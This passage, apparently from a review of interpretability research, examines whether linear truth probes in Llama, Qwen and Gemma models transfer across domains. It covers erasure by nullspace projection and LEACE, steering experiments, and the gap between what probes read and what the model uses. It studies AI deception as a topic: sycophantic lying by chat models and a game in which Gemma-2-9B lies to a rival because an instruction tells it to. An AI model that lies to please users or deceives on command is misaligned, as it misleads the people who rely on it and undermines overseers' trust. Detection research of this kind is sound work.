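*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares transfer in base models, which are trained to predict text, with transfer in chat models, which are base models trained further to act as assistants. It trains probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tests them on sycophantic lying. Their AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 (70B) and 0.59 (8B) in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also more similar in the base versions.

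If a cue in the datasets were the only reason for poor transfer, further training of the network should make little difference. The drop in transfer after training suggests that the training changed how the activations encode sycophancy relative to other falsehoods, which a single transfer matrix couldn't show. Even in the base models, though, the score of 0.74 is far below the near-perfect scores of probes trained on the target data.

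The finding depends partly on how the probe is trained, since in two Qwen models the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights. The researchers suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but both changes could be separate effects of the same training. Testing the explanation would require altering the geometry and measuring whether the model gives in more often.

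### Erasing directions

Joint training finds directions that work everywhere, but ordinary training on one dataset doesn't isolate directions that work only there. To find both, the researchers used a two-stage version of iterative nullspace projection, a method that repeatedly finds a predictive direction and deletes it:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its weight vector to length 1, giving a direction v.
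2. Remove that direction from every activation: h′ = h − (v·h)v.
3. Train another joint probe on what remains, which gives a second direction at right angles to the first, and repeat.
4. After removing the shared directions, train probes on one domain at a time, again removing each direction before looking for the next.

The first joint direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain, and the next four also worked across domains. In the second stage, most directions did well on their own domain and were near chance on the others. The researchers had also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. The paper gives the total number of shared directions as 14 in the main text but 21 or 22 in the appendix.

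Each of the five successful joint directions could still be a sum of domain-specific directions. If every domain has at least five usable directions of its own, training can combine them into five different sums. The second stage found four further directions in each domain, so such redundancy is plausible.

The domain-specific directions could also reflect shortcuts rather than truth, since a shortcut could predict the label in one dataset and nothing elsewhere. Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the true claims and their false versions, and it could have made claims false in different ways in different domains. The experiment shows that domain-specific predictive directions exist, but not that they all represent truth.

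A second experiment used LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues (2023) that removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a label. It makes the average activation the same for both classes while changing the activations as little as possible. The researchers used it to erase one kind of truth, applied the same change to the activations for every domain, and then trained new probes.

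For example, suppose activations have three entries, and truth in domains A, B and C lies along the directions (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). True and false statements are again four standard deviations apart, and the noise is equal on every entry. Erasing truth in domain A removes the first entry.

| Probe and test | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on B, tested on A | 0.955 | 0.5 |
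| Trained on B, tested on B | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| Trained on C, tested on C | 0.998 | 0.955 |
| Trained on B, tested on C | 0.913 | 0.5 |

After the erasure, probes for B and C still work on their own domains but no longer transfer to each other, so the transfer depended entirely on the direction that both shared with A. The score of 0.913 alone could not have shown this.

The real results were similar. Performance on the erased domain fell to chance, while probes for the other domains remained almost perfect on their own data. These probes still transferred to some domains but not others, depending on both the erased domain and the training domain. Truth can't depend on a single direction in these datasets, because erasing that direction would have damaged performance in every domain.

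To summarise the pattern, the researchers fitted a model in which the amount by which each probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5 is a sum of contributions from directions shared by different groups of domains. The best fit gave the largest contributions to directions shared by three to six domains. This supports partial sharing, but the size of each contribution is uncertain because AUROC can't rise above 1, so contributions don't add up as the model assumes, and because the model can't represent scores below chance.

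### Steering along the directions

Erasure tests what probes can still read. To test what the model uses, the researchers changed its internal computation and measured the effect on its answers. They ran this experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. Each question had a right answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured

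difference = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

and then added a fixed multiple of a truth direction to the computation at layer 15. An increase in the difference means that the model favours the right answer more strongly.

On average, the domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. If the model originally made the right answer three times as probable as the wrong one, that ratio would become about 3.15 with a domain-specific direction and 2.80 with the general one. Most of the change came from questions on which the model already favoured the right answer, so steering adjusted its confidence more than it corrected mistakes.

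The choice of test favours the specific directions, because SimpleQA asks for facts and many of those directions came from datasets of factual statements. The general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A test in which the model is under pressure to agree with a user might rank the directions differently. The experiment also compared 14 specific directions with only one general direction. Testing random directions of the same size would help show whether a change of 0.05 has anything to do with truth.

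The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. The experiment can't test this directly. The procedure finds the specific directions after removing the general one, so they are at right angles to it and can't combine to form it. If the general direction is a combination, it combines other directions that the first stage removed.

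Steering can also fail because of how a researcher fitted the probe. Emneby and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B prompts ending in "was born in 19" and recorded which decade it predicted. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along a direction with the same component from another person's. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its prediction should move towards the second person's decade. The table shows the average squared error in decades, relative to the second person.

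| Direction | Error after the swap |
|---|---|
| No swap | 13.7 |
| Unpenalised probe | 13.7 |
| Penalised probe | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the effect of the swap | 6.4 |

The unpenalised probe had no effect on the answer, although the network clearly has a direction that influences it. The researchers chose the penalty by its effect on the swaps, which gave the penalised probe an advantage. The unpenalised probe also predicted birth years less accurately on new examples, which would have been a warning. In their other test, on a small network trained on artificial sequences, there was no such warning. The unpenalised probe predicted held-out values with less than a tenth of the penalised probe's error but still had almost no effect on the output.

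Better transfer doesn't guarantee a stronger effect either. In a version of Jayabahu's game where Gemma-2-9B lied because of an instruction, the model was steered at layer 32 along the direction of each of the two probes. When the secret number was 1, the model told a rival the truth in 16% to 93% of trials with the allies-only direction, depending on the strength of the push. With the joint direction, the range was only 37% to 52%, even though that direction was the better guide to the secret number. At a given strength, the push was the same on every trial, so these changes could reflect a bias towards answering "1" instead of a change in how the model used the secret number.

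*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the count even though probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same positions, but changing those activations had little effect.

Measuring both what a probe reads and what affects the model's output can narrow down which parts of the probe matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they matched a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer much more often than removing the same number of features that ranked highly only on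 the probe list.
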